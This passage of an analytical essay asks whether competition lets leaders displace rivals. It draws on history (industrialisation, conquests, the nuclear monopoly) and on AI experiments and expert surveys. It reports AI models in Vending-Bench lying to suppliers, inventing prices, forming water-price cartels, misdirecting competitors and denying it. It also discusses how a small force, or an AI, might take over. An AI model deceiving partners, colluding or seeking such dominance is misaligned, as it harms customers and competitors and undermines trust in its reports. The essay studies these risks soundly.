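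The gap in intensity of use, by contrast, has widened. By the same kind of calculation, non-Western countries used an 1820 technology at 55% of the Western intensity and a 1983 technology at 24%. This trend fits the data only loosely. The average country's intensity of use is lowest for machines from around 1900, at 27% of the Western level for cars and 24% for harvesters, compared with 55% for personal computers and 47% for the internet. Digital technology may be spreading more evenly than the trend implies, or the countries with good data on it may be richer.

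To see how much these differences matter, Comin and Mestieri put them into a growth model in which the best available technology improves by 0.2% a year until 1765 and by 2% a year afterwards. In the model, the income ratio between the West and the rest grows by a factor of 2.95 from 1820 to 2000, about three-quarters of the actual factor of 3.9. Late arrival explains around half of the model's divergence in the nineteenth century, and low intensity explains the divergence in the twentieth. If intensity had not diverged, the ratio in 2000 would have been nearly the same as in 1820.

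A simple calculation gives a similar result. At 2% annual growth, a leader is 2.3 times as rich as a follower 42 years behind it on the same path, but only 7% richer than one three and a half years behind. So delays in the arrival of technology now explain very little of the gap between rich and poor countries. A farmer in Mali may get a mobile phone only a few years after a farmer in Ohio but still have no tractor.

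Comin and Mestieri don't know why intensity of use diverged. Newer technologies don't seem to need more capital than older ones, and the quality of countries' institutions has, if anything, converged. Their model also relies on the strong assumption that the 25 technologies are typical of everything people invented over two centuries.

### Followers that caught up

Some countries that had fallen behind later caught up or narrowed the gap. American warships forced Japan to open its ports in 1854, and the Japanese government spent the following decades importing machines, hiring foreign engineers and sending students abroad. Japan defeated Russia in 1905. South Korea's income per head was roughly a tenth of the American level in 1960 and is around two-thirds of it now, so it grew on average about three percentage points a year faster than America's for about 60 years. China's income per head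 rose from about a twentieth of the American level in 1978 to more than a quarter now.

Countries that caught up, such as Japan and South Korea, relied heavily on imitation, as firms do in Alchian's account, but they also had to export to pay for foreign machines. Low wages made their early exports cheap, and they invested the earnings in more capital and in products that were harder to make. Although it was the leader, the US helped Japan and South Korea by opening its market to them, because it wanted strong allies in the Cold War.

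ChatGDP reproduces a comment from Rasmus Andersen, who read a draft and thinks Mali is more typical than these countries. Generations after their invention, electricity and computers are still only partly in use across much of the world, so many followers may never complete the leader's path. Andersen also worries about what would happen if machines took over low-wage work, since that was how the successful followers got started.

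Even the countries that caught up took decades to do it. They needed time to build schools, roads and power stations, and to replace officials and owners who preferred the old arrangements, which in Japan involved a civil war.

### Whether it matters who invents first

A follower may also overtake the country that invented a technology. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that this is normal. The technologies that matter most are general-purpose ones such as electricity, which nearly every industry can use. They raise a country's productivity only after many ordinary firms have adopted them, and adoption depends on having plenty of competent engineers as well as a few brilliant ones.

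In his account, Britain led the early Industrial Revolution because its trade associations connected a large class of mechanics and engineers with scientists and entrepreneurs. Germany later had the best chemists, but the US gained more by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts across its industries. American firms had pioneered fewer than a third of the relevant innovations in steel, electricity, chemicals and cars. In the 1980s Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics, but American firms used computers across a much larger part of their economy.

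If Ding is right, the country with the best AI laboratories won't necessarily pull away from the others. That weakens the claim that leads widen, at least for leads in invention. Countries that are slow to adopt AI could still fall behind, and Ding thinks the US is currently better placed than China to spread AI skills through its economy.

*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of reviews with a reply from Ding, identifies weaknesses in this account. Drezner objects that nobody can tell in advance which technologies will become general-purpose. He adds that if their benefits take decades to appear, a shift in power begins long before any government would think to respond. He also argues that the account leaves out politics, since adoption creates losers who may resist it.

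Wei and her co-author Etel Solingen want to know in advance which training institutions work, because otherwise one can look at a country that succeeded and call whatever schools it had effective. Ding concedes that he doesn't specify the institutions' exact form, which ranged from evening lectures for mechanics to computer science degrees, but he says they all served to spread engineering skills widely.

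David Kang offers a simpler explanation for Japan: it had too few people. By his figures, Japan would have needed about three times the American income per head to match the US economy. However, he overstates the American population of the 1990s, and Ding puts Japan's population at about half of America's. China has four times as many people as the US, so it needs only a quarter of the American income per head to match the US economy.

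Ding replies that power depends on efficiency as well as size, and that Japan's challenge was real. In the early 1990s, Japan's income per head peaked at about 85% of the American level and its total output at 71%, compared with around 65% for China's output today. But the two figures for Japan are inconsistent, because a country with half of America's population and 85% of its income per head should have about 43% of its output. The 71% presumably reflects a very strong yen, so Kang's point about population seems stronger than Ding allows.

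Kang also gives growth rates for 1990 to 2019 of 9.5% a year for China and about 1% for Japan. (His dollar figures for China would imply 15% a year, which is much too high.) At those rates, China's output relative to Japan's rose about tenfold in 29 years, though neither country invented much that the other couldn't copy. Ordinary catch-up growth was enough to reverse the ranking of two large economies within a generation.

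Wei and Solingen ask whether AI is a special case, because it may replace workers quickly and spread by replicating itself. This seems like the most important question about applying Ding's theory to superintelligence. Ding attributes slow adoption largely to a shortage of people who can fit a new technology into existing firms. An AI that could do this work would remove much of that delay, though it would still need electricity, machines and permission to use them.

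### How states disappear

War can remove competitors. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal points out in *State Death* that half the countries on a map of the world in 1816 no longer exist. *Introducing the International System(s) Dataset* uses broader criteria than earlier lists and counts 363 states between 1816 and 2011, including a hundred that those lists missed. It lists 134 states in 1816. Conquest, voluntary accession and unification reduced the number until 1912, and it has risen since 1945.

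People whose state loses its independence don't always lose much else. When Bavaria joined the German Empire in 1871, its king kept his throne and its farmers kept their land. Britain defeated the Zulu kingdom in 1879 and broke it up, and the Zulu eventually lost most of their territory as well as their independence. Both states were displaced, but only the Zulu case was a disaster for the people who lived there.

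Location as well as strength affected which states survived, so a weak state on a remote island could outlast a well-run one between two empires. Fazal (2004) argues in *State Death in the International System* that states caught between two rivals were especially vulnerable. Each rival fears that the other will seize the country in between, and neither can convincingly promise not to, so one of them may seize it even if both would prefer to leave it alone. Poland suffered from a similar position among Russia, Prussia and Austria, which had divided it among themselves by 1795.

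Since 1945 states have rarely disappeared. Fazal attributes this partly to a new norm that conquest is illegitimate. After Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, a US-led coalition restored Kuwait's independence within months. Other possible explanations include nuclear weapons and American dominance. The norm has mostly applied to states that had little to gain from conquest, and it might not hold if a state could easily take over its neighbours.

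Counting only recognised states could also exaggerate how safe the world has become. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) describes a book by Douglas Lemke that includes unrecognised groups that controlled territory at some point since 1810. Defeat in war raises their risk of death too. But the norm of sovereignty after 1945 appears to have lowered their death rate even more than that of recognised states, which is surprising if the norm protects only those states.

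### Which kinds of organisation won

Competition eliminated individual states and also changed what kinds of organisation there were. In late medieval Europe, kingdoms such as France competed with Italian city-states and the Hanseatic League, an alliance of trading towns strong enough to defeat Denmark in 1370. The territorial state eventually replaced both. Hendrik Spruyt argued in *The Sovereign State and Its Competitors* (1994) that superior force was only part of the reason.

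A king could impose one currency, one set of weights and measures and one system of courts, which made trade cheaper. Foreign rulers could also sign a treaty with him and expect his subjects to keep it. Nobody could bind all the League's towns to a treaty, so foreign rulers could never be sure which towns would comply. Territorial states therefore preferred to deal with one another, and some towns and princes copied or joined them. City-states lasted longer, in Venice's case until 1797, because to outsiders they looked much like small territorial states.

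In this account, an actor's fitness depends heavily on who its partners are. The League lost ground as more of the powers around it became states, even where its ships and merchants were as good as before. The process took several centuries, and the towns mostly survived as parts of states.

Peter Turchin and colleagues have tested whether war made societies larger and more complex. In 2013 they published a simulation of Africa and Eurasia from 1500 BC to AD 1500, in which neighbouring communities fight and winners may annex losers and impose their institutions. Military techniques spread from the steppe, where people first fought on horseback. The simulation accounted for about 65% of the variation in where large states appeared. In 2022 a larger team compared 17 possible causes of social complexity, using data on 373 past societies. Agricultural productivity and military technology, particularly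 iron weapons and cavalry, best explained complexity.

These are better tests than a story about one empire, because they include places where large states didn't arise. They still can't rule out unrecorded causes, and the 2022 study works in steps of a century. In the simulation, war favoured the institutions that hold large groups together, rather than ruthlessness. This partly supports Millidge's view that competition rewards cooperation, although the cooperation served to defeat outsiders.

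In *Empires of the Weak*, Sharman doubts the usual explanation of Europe's rise, that constant war forced European states to develop better guns, tactics and governments, which they then used to conquer other continents. He denies that Europeans had any general military superiority between 1500 and the late eighteenth century. His article *Myths of military revolution* adds that the features of this supposed revolution were missing from Europe's expeditions to Asia, Africa and the Americas.

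In *The West was lucky to win*, the economist Arnold Kling quotes a more general warning from Sharman that victory depends on shifting combinations of factors such as leadership and morale, and that in hindsight people tend to see whatever the winner did as correct. This would make it hard for states to learn from war. A state that fights one major war in a generation gets very little evidence about which practices helped, so it may copy the wrong ones, and bad practices can survive alongside good ones for a long time.

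### Conquest by small forces

An actor can displace its rivals without outgrowing them. In an essay on three sixteenth-century conquerors, Kokotajlo argues that a small force can take over large parts of the world with only moderate advantages, and that an AI might do the same.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people. He took the emperor hostage in the capital, Tenochtitlán. When a Spanish force twice the size of his own came to arrest him, he defeated it and recruited the survivors. The next year he had to fight his way out of the city, with heavy losses. For the final assault in May 1521 he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, so about 99% of the army that destroyed the Aztec empire was local. The Spanish later broke their treaties with these allies and ruled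 them too.

Francisco Pizarro had 168 soldiers when he reached the Inca empire in 1532, during an epidemic and a civil war. He ambushed the emperor at a meeting, gave orders through him for some months, then killed him and ruled through puppet emperors. One of them, Manco Inca, escaped and destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but he couldn't retake the capital. The Spanish didn't gain complete control until 1572.

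Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand European soldiers, seized ports around the Indian Ocean to control its trade for Portugal. Some of his enemies had more cannons than he did. Kokotajlo says Albuquerque completed this plan by 1513, but Albuquerque failed to take Aden that year and secured Hormuz only in 1515.

Kokotajlo thinks better technology was necessary but not enough. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his weapons and gone home. He suggests that the conquerors also had more experience of this kind of war and diplomacy. Pizarro could learn from Cortés, and the Portuguese had been seizing African ports for a century, while their opponents had to work out who the Europeans were and what they wanted.

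Several readers replied that disease was the main cause of these conquests. Kokotajlo answers that smallpox arrived only with the force sent to arrest Cortés, that it killed his allies as well, and that a huge army still defended Tenochtitlán. These are good reasons to doubt that disease alone defeated the Aztecs. They are weaker for Peru, where the epidemic came before Pizarro and may have set off the civil war by killing the previous emperor. Albuquerque had no epidemic, so Kokotajlo uses his case to show that disease wasn't essential.

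Sharman's account makes this case less impressive. He writes that Europeans gained supremacy at sea by default, because Asia's large land powers mostly didn't care about war and trade there. Albuquerque won something the region's strongest states weren't trying very hard to keep. On land, Europeans largely deferred to these empires because they "stood little chance" against them, as Sharman writes in a passage quoted in the New York Journal of Books review of *Empires of the Weak*. The Mughal empire was founded after Albuquerque's death and ruled most of India for much of the next two centuries.

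Historians who stress local allies might call the fall of Tenochtitlán a revolt of the Aztecs' subjects and enemies, in which the Spanish contributed some useful weapons and ended up in power. Kokotajlo counts the alliances as evidence of the conquerors' skill, and the Spanish probably did need skill to make them. But no amount of skill would have won them 80,000 warriors if the Aztecs had been popular with their neighbours.

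Kokotajlo denies that he picked unusual successes, and says that the conquerors of this period had few failures. Some of those failures were severe, however. Pánfilo de Narváez, the commander who had failed to arrest Cortés, marched inland in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, of whom only four eventually reached Mexico. He had plenty of experience and weapons similar to those of Cortés, but he didn't find a rich empire with discontented subjects.

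The British East India Company did something similar in India. At the Battle of Plassey in 1757, its army of about 3,000 defeated a much larger Bengali one because Robert Clive had already made a deal with one of the Bengali commanders, Mir Jafar, who kept his troops out of the fight. Within a decade the company was collecting Bengal's taxes, which helped pay for further conquests. As in Mexico, the decisive advantage was an ally inside the opponent's camp, and Mir Jafar depended on the company for the rest of his life.

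### The nuclear monopoly

The US was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. It also had the world's largest economy by far, undamaged by the war. If a technological lead of a few years were enough to dominate the world, this would have been the time to do it. Some people suggested trying, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who proposed threatening the Soviet Union with war if it refused international control of atomic energy.

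The US didn't attack the Soviet Union while it was the only country with atomic bombs, partly because it had very few of them. It had nine in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948, according to figures the government later declassified, and specialists needed about two days to assemble one. Only a few dozen aircraft could carry them. Bombing might have destroyed several Soviet cities, but the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe in return. The US had also cut its forces from 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947, and the public did not want another war. Many American leaders also thought an unprovoked attack would be wrong.

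The nuclear monopoly didn't even give the US much leverage. Stalin blockaded West Berlin in 1948 although he had no bomb yet. In the 1946 talks on nuclear control, each side had asked the other to take the greater risk. The US offered to give up its weapons once an international authority controlled dangerous nuclear work worldwide. The Soviet Union wanted the weapons destroyed first and refused to give up its veto over punishments for violations.

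American officials also misjudged how long their lead would last. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need up to twenty years to build a bomb. In July 1949, two months before the Soviet test, the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most likely date. It helped Soviet scientists to know that a bomb could work, which they could learn without spying. Spies in the Manhattan Project also saved them time with a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, but the scientists still had to produce the plutonium.

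Britain tested a nuclear bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers within about a decade. Today there are nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel (which has never confirmed it) and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and later dismantled them. So most countries with the scientists and money to copy this technology have either chosen not to or given in to pressure from others.

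The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, is part of the explanation. It recognises five nuclear powers and requires them to negotiate towards disarmament. The other members accept inspections and promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and in return they get access to civilian nuclear technology. Nearly every country has joined, though India, Pakistan and Israel never did and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Alliances probably mattered at least as much. West Germany and Japan could do without a bomb because the US promised to defend them. The US also pressured allies such as South Korea and Taiwan when they tried to build one.

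The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty left in place the head start of the countries that built the bomb first, and it made a ranking of states more or less permanent without displacing any of them. The treaty was easier to enforce because making bomb fuel takes large plants or reactors, which inspectors and satellites have a fair chance of finding, and because plutonium, unlike software, can't be sent over the internet.

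### From decades to years

The cases differ considerably in how large the lead was and in what the losers lost.

| Case | Lead | Time to copy | What the losers lost | What sped or slowed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial Revolution | Western incomes 1.9 times others' in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000 | Decades for the successful followers; others never finished | Mostly ground relative to the leaders | Light use of machines widened the gap; exports and imported know-how narrowed it |
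| State deaths since 1816 | Often just a stronger neighbour | Varied | Independence, and sometimes land and lives | Rivalry between neighbours sped it; norms after 1945 slowed it |
| Mexico and Peru | Steel, guns, horses and experience | Too long to prevent defeat | Independence, land and very many lives | Local allies, disease and civil war sped it |
| Portuguese ports | Better ships, similar guns | Varied | Ports and trade; the large empires lost little | Land empires' indifference to the sea sped it |
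| Nuclear monopoly | Total, but with few bombs | 4 years for the Soviet Union, 19 for China | Little | Spying sped copying; alliances and the treaty slowed it |

The historical evidence is a biased sample. Comin and Mestieri's Western countries include Japan, which was poor in 1820. Counting a country that caught up as Western makes the remaining followers look less successful than followers as a whole were. Older lists of states left out entire regional systems of states, so studies based on them missed many state deaths. If the nuclear monopoly had ended in a war that destroyed most of the world's universities, few historians would be around to discuss it, so the peaceful outcome is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

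It is also too easy to define fitness by who won. Anyone who knows the result can find an advantage the winner had, such as the US's machine tools, territorial states' uniform currencies or Cortés's experience. A fair test has to name the trait first and then count how often actors that had it lost. Kokotajlo did predict that he would find a third conqueror like Cortés and Pizarro, but he was looking for a success. Turchin's comparisons are fairer, and Ding's forecast about the US and China is fairer still, because nobody knows the result yet.

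Speed is the hardest thing to judge from these cases. At ten times the speed, South Korea's catch-up would have taken six years, which is too short for any country to educate a generation of engineers. Followers in a fast transition would need some substitute, such as AI that does the engineers' work. But Cortés destroyed the Aztec Empire in about two years, at a time when technology hardly changed from one decade to the next. Displacement can be much faster than the technological progress behind it, so it could happen even without a rapid intelligence explosion.

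The American nuclear monopoly is the closest of these cases in length to the transition some people expect, and the one in which the leader used its lead least. But building one bomb didn't make the next discovery easier in the way that better AI might, so the American lead didn't grow by itself while the US waited. The US also held back partly because bombs could destroy Soviet cities but couldn't occupy or govern them. A state with superintelligent AI might be able to occupy and govern cities with very few soldiers, and would then need other reasons for restraint.

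## Experiments, strategy games and expert surveys

Researchers have run small artificial contests many times with AI systems and with people, changing one condition at a time, which they can't do with historical cases such as the Industrial Revolution. They have also asked experts what a real race would bring. None of the contests includes a superintelligence. They can show how people and present AI systems behave under pressure to win, so they are mostly evidence about whether competition favours unwelcome traits, as Hendrycks predicted it would among AIs.

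### What winning does to honesty

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open-weight language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over audiences. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for politicians and social media posts about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version most of the audience preferred. In a second variant of the training, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

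The trained models usually beat their untrained versions, though not by much. After training, Llama won about 56% of its sales contests, where 50% would be a tie. Real people had similar tastes to the simulated customers. In 925 comparisons, the real people preferred the trained Llama's product description 56% of the time.

El and Zou then had a larger model, GPT-4o, look for harmful content in the messages. They made 20 comparisons between trained and untrained models, and harmful content increased in 18 of them. These are the percentages of messages with such content for the models that also learned from comments:

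| Harmful content | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Populism in elections | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Encouraging harmful behaviour on social media | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |

The most striking of these changes, which the abstract reports as a 188.6% increase in disinformation, amounts to about three more posts in every hundred. Some of the other changes are too small to mean much. Qwen's misrepresentation, for example, rose from about 9 pitches to 13 across 1,024 test products, which could easily be chance. The abstract also pairs a "6.3% increase in sales" with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The method that gained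 6.3 percentage points in head-to-head contests raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%.

Llama's social media posts became more popular while containing less disinformation, so deception wasn't necessary for winning. Deception probably increased elsewhere because nothing discouraged it. The simulated customers saw the pitches but not the product descriptions, so they couldn't penalise false claims. El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful, but this didn't prevent the increase.

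Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is a longer test, in which an AI model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year and tries to end up with as much money as possible. It starts with $500, finds suppliers, sets prices and answers customers' complaints. In a version called the Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email one another.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes the September round, with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The company counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it deliberately made one up. All three models lied to suppliers by this standard. Opus 5.5 once reduced the prices it had paid by about 21% and told a new supplier that its last distributor had charged the lower figures. In another run, a supplier matched a quote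 that Opus 5.5 had invented.

Both of these lies came from solo runs, with no rival AIs. A goal of making money was enough to produce them, so competition between AIs can't explain them.

It is also unclear whether lying helps. GPT-6 Astra, which never lied according to Andon Labs, has the highest solo average at $15,515, compared with $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol and $9,235 for Opus 5.5. In April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reportedly beat Anthropic's Opus 4.7 in the Arena with cleaner tactics, but Blockchain News attributes this claim to OpenAI's chief executive, who is not a neutral source. These comparisons are between different models, and the more successful ones may just be better at business. We can't tell from them what GPT-6 Astra would have earned if it had lied too.

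Ordinary safety tests may not predict this behaviour. Anthropic reported in July that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Five days later, according to TechFeed, Andon Labs published results in which Opus 5 lied to suppliers and broke agreements with competitors.

### Cooperation, and who pays for it

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) describes the experiment that comes closest to meeting Lewontin's conditions for selection. Twelve AI agents start with 10 units of a resource each. In every round they pair up, and one agent in each pair decides how much to give its partner, which receives twice that amount. All the agents end up with more if they all give generously, but any single agent does better by keeping what it has.

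Two agents never meet twice, so a recipient can't give anything back to its donor. But each donor sees what the recipient gave in the previous round, and some of what earlier agents in the chain gave, so a reputation for generosity can benefit the donor. After 12 rounds, the richer half of the agents survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies, write their own and join the next generation. Vallinder and Hughes ran the experiment five times for each of three models, with ten generations per run and the same model for every agent in a run.

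Cooperation grew in three of the five runs with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, agents became slightly poorer over the generations in all five runs, and with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, several increases ended in a crash. One Claude agent in the first generation planned to open by giving 40% of its resources, and one in the tenth planned to give 62%. The corresponding GPT-4o agents planned to give 20% and 6%.

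The three successful Claude runs began with average donations of 50% to 54%, and the two failed runs began with 44% and 47%. Slightly higher initial donations may have decided the outcome, though five runs are too few to be sure.

Selection seems to explain only part of the change. As with the two firms that automated their work, a population's average can shift because some members replace others or because the traits themselves change. In the best Claude run, generous agents were more likely to survive in six generations, but the effect was fairly weak. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors they learned from, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Vallinder and Hughes suggest, but didn't directly test, that each model has its own bias when it revises a strategy. If they are right, the same selection rule can produce a generous society or a stingy one,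 depending on how a developer trained the model.

In another version of the experiment, a donor could punish its partner by spending some units to take away twice as many. This made the Claude agents richer on average and the Gemini agents much poorer, because Gemini agents punished in 14% of encounters and Claude agents in only 0.06%.

All three models are long out of date, and real markets would mix agents from different developers. A generous Claude agent might do badly among GPT-4o agents that took its donations and gave nothing back. The experiment didn't test this because it never put different models in the same game.

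They do meet in the Arena, where cooperation often means fixing prices. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes a round from February 2026 in which Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. The model also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and later denied it.

In the July round, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks for less than $2.15 a bottle, when the wholesale price was $1.50. Its competitors, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 (from the Chinese company Moonshot AI), agreed. Sol immediately cut its price to $2.14. Opus 5 sold no water that night and matched the new price the next day. Sol then complained to the simulated management and asked it to fine or disqualify Opus 5. Over the whole round, Inc. Russia reports, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol two and Kimi K3 one. The management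 accepted complaints but never acted on them, so the only penalty for breaking a promise was whatever the other models did in response.

A cartel is a good example of what critics of Millidge's optimism had in mind. The sellers cooperate, and their customers pay more for water until the cartel collapses.

The models knew they were in a simulation, and Andon Labs conceded that the test was better at producing individual observations than reliable rankings. The company's co-founder Lukas Petersson nonetheless argued that people can usually tell a game from real life, and that nobody has shown that AI models can. We know this about people because we have watched how they behave outside games.

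Repeated rounds also show roughly how much behaviour carries over from one version of a model to the next. Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. Two months later, Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times but never took part in it. Among earlier Claude models, Opus 4.8 had largely dropped the deceptive and power-seeking tactics of its predecessors, but they returned with Fable 5, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. OpenAI's models became less honest, as GPT-6 Sol was the first of them that Andon Labs had caught lying to suppliers.

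In the breeder's equation, this would be low heritability. A developer that removes a bad trait may still see it return in the next release. The evidence is thin because each round had only four to six games and the opponents changed.

### How much the winner takes

The Arena also measures how unequal competitors become. In September, each model began with $500, a third of the combined total. After a simulated year, GPT-6 Sol had $10,530 on average, Opus 5.5 had $8,094 and Grok 4.7 had $7,930, or about 40%, 30% and 30% of the total. Grok 4.7's share fell slightly even though its money grew almost sixteenfold, a mild case of relative displacement.

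These modest gaps are weak evidence about runaway leads, because a street has a limited number of customers and selling more water doesn't make a model more capable. If the leader could spend its profits on becoming a better competitor, as an AI company can, the gaps might keep widening.

People have played out that kind of race in Intelligence Rising, a strategy game in which teams represent governments and AI companies, such as China, the US, Microsoft and Baidu. The teams compete for researchers, data and computing power while trying to build what the game calls radically transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024, nearly 200 hours of play. Its evidence is what the three lead facilitators recalled in structured interviews.

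The facilitators summed up the usual ending as "winners take all rather than winner takes all", because teams often reached the technology at the same time. Theft may be part of the reason, since stealing trained models or secret algorithms was among the most common events in the games. This supports the view that secrets are hard to keep, although the players stole from human organisations rather than the sealed-off AI researchers that Kokotajlo imagined.

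Having several winners did not guarantee peace. Companies generally sided with their home governments, and the bloc that was losing the race often used military force to stop the other from deploying its AI. Cutting off chip supplies slowed development but did not stop it, and made the situation less stable. A competitor that expects to lose has less reason to be careful, and *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* points to this same danger in its title.

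AI companies in the games tended to stress safety when they talked to governments but often neglected it internally. Cooperation usually required a government to step in, by nationalising companies in China or forming partnerships with them in the US. Even when the players agreed to slow down, they found it hard to trust one another and often cheated. The facilitators still didn't conclude that coordination was hopeless, because good outcomes almost always required it. Over the four years, the facilitators became more worried about a war over AI. They also became more willing to accept that China might win the race if an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states.

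The facilitators helped design the game, and one of its purposes is to make people aware of catastrophic risks from AI. It also puts players into a race from the start, so their racing is not very informative. Theft, secret cheating and the split along national lines are more informative, because players could have behaved otherwise. Still, players face no real consequences for starting a war over Taiwan, and real leaders would probably be more cautious.

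### What 272 experts expect

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks from AI over the five years to 2030. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then change their answers. They ran three rounds in late 2025, and experts rated the severity of only the risks within their expertise.

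Two of the risks are directly relevant. "Competitive dynamics" means that AI developers or states race for an advantage and therefore release unsafe systems. "Power centralization" means that a few groups gain power and resources through AI, leaving the benefits unequally distributed. The experts estimated the probability of a catastrophe from each risk under current practices, and again assuming that governments and companies made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to prevent it.

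| | Average severity (1 to 5) | Catastrophe under current practices | 95% interval | Catastrophe with pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% | 7% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% | 11% |

Racing and concentrated power were both among the five most severe risks. The experts apparently think racing would be easier to fix, since the estimate falls by more than half for racing and by about two-fifths for concentrated power. One participant explained that the organisations developing AI are often in the best position to capture its benefits, so their advantage reinforces itself.

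The lower estimates assume that governments and companies make an effort, but getting rivals to do so is the main difficulty in a race. An expert could consistently believe both that restraint would work very well and that nobody will exercise it. The study also left "pragmatic" efforts vague, so experts may have imagined quite different policies.

The study defines a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable harm to society, such as a global collapse of democracy. It needn't involve anyone taking over the world. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these outcomes aren't equally bad. A financial crisis could easily cost $100 billion and leave the same countries and companies in charge. Forecasting tournaments with stricter definitions, such as 800 million deaths, have produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

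The definition of power centralization also combines relative and absolute displacement. An expert who expects AI companies to get much richer while everyone else gets somewhat richer could rate power centralization as highly as one who expects a dictatorship.

The intervals in the table show uncertainty about the panel's average, and individual experts can disagree far more than that. Another question better shows the spread of opinion. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice, and 23.5% included power centralization. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%. Competitive dynamics wasn't in the top five, although it had tied for the highest severity. Perhaps specialists in competitive dynamics worry about it more than other experts do, or perhaps experts see it as a cause of other disasters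 and chose those instead.

The panel also thought that AI users and the public were most exposed to these risks, while developers and governments had the most responsibility for preventing them. This resembles the race model in which a catastrophe harms bystanders far more than the racers.

### How independent the evidence is

All of this work suggests competition can make actors less careful or less honest. The small models produced more false statements in most tests after being trained to please an audience, the human players neglected safety, and the experts expect serious harm from racing. There is much less agreement that one actor will take everything. The September Arena games ended with three solvent competitors, Intelligence Rising often ended with several winners, and the experts did not estimate the chance of a single winner.

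The agreement is weaker evidence because the researchers didn't work independently. Alexander Saeri, who led the expert survey, also co-wrote the paper on Intelligence Rising. The Anh Han, who helped develop the evolutionary models of AI races and regulation, co-wrote the survey, and many of its authors served on its panel. People who study AI risk have read much of the same literature, and the Delphi method encourages them to learn from one another. That can correct misunderstandings but not an assumption that nearly everyone on the panel shares. The economists who forecast 2.5% growth would probably have judged the potential gains differently.

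The experiments with AI have a different weakness, because the models they test change so quickly. Someone who saw only the July vending results might have concluded that competition turns Claude models into cartel organisers, but by September the newest model refused to join one. More useful experiments would test the same models under several sets of rules and repeat the comparison with each new generation. A behaviour that kept appearing under one set of rules, generation after generation, would be much better evidence of selection pressure than a single cartel.

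## AI developers so far: how long leads last

Companies have been competing to build the most capable AI model since about 2023, so there is now a record of how long leads last. If early leads tend to grow, that should show up first among these companies, because they can spend what they earn on better models.

### Who leads, and for how long

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, first place changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median model held it for about seven weeks.

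This makes the contest look more open than it was, because the new leading model often comes from the same company as the old one. In the scores Epoch published with its GPT-4 analysis, OpenAI led with a succession of six models from August 2025 to early June 2026, except for about three weeks when Google led with Gemini 3 Pro. Another edition of the scores shows Google leading for two more weeks, in February and March.

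The differences at the top are also small, and it isn't clear whether Anthropic took the lead from OpenAI in June 2026. ProPakistani, a news site, reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had passed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 points to 160, giving Anthropic its first lead since June 2024. But the scores that accompany the GPT-4 analysis put GPT-5.5 Pro ahead, at 161.3 to 161.0, and the error range for each model is about 158 to 170.

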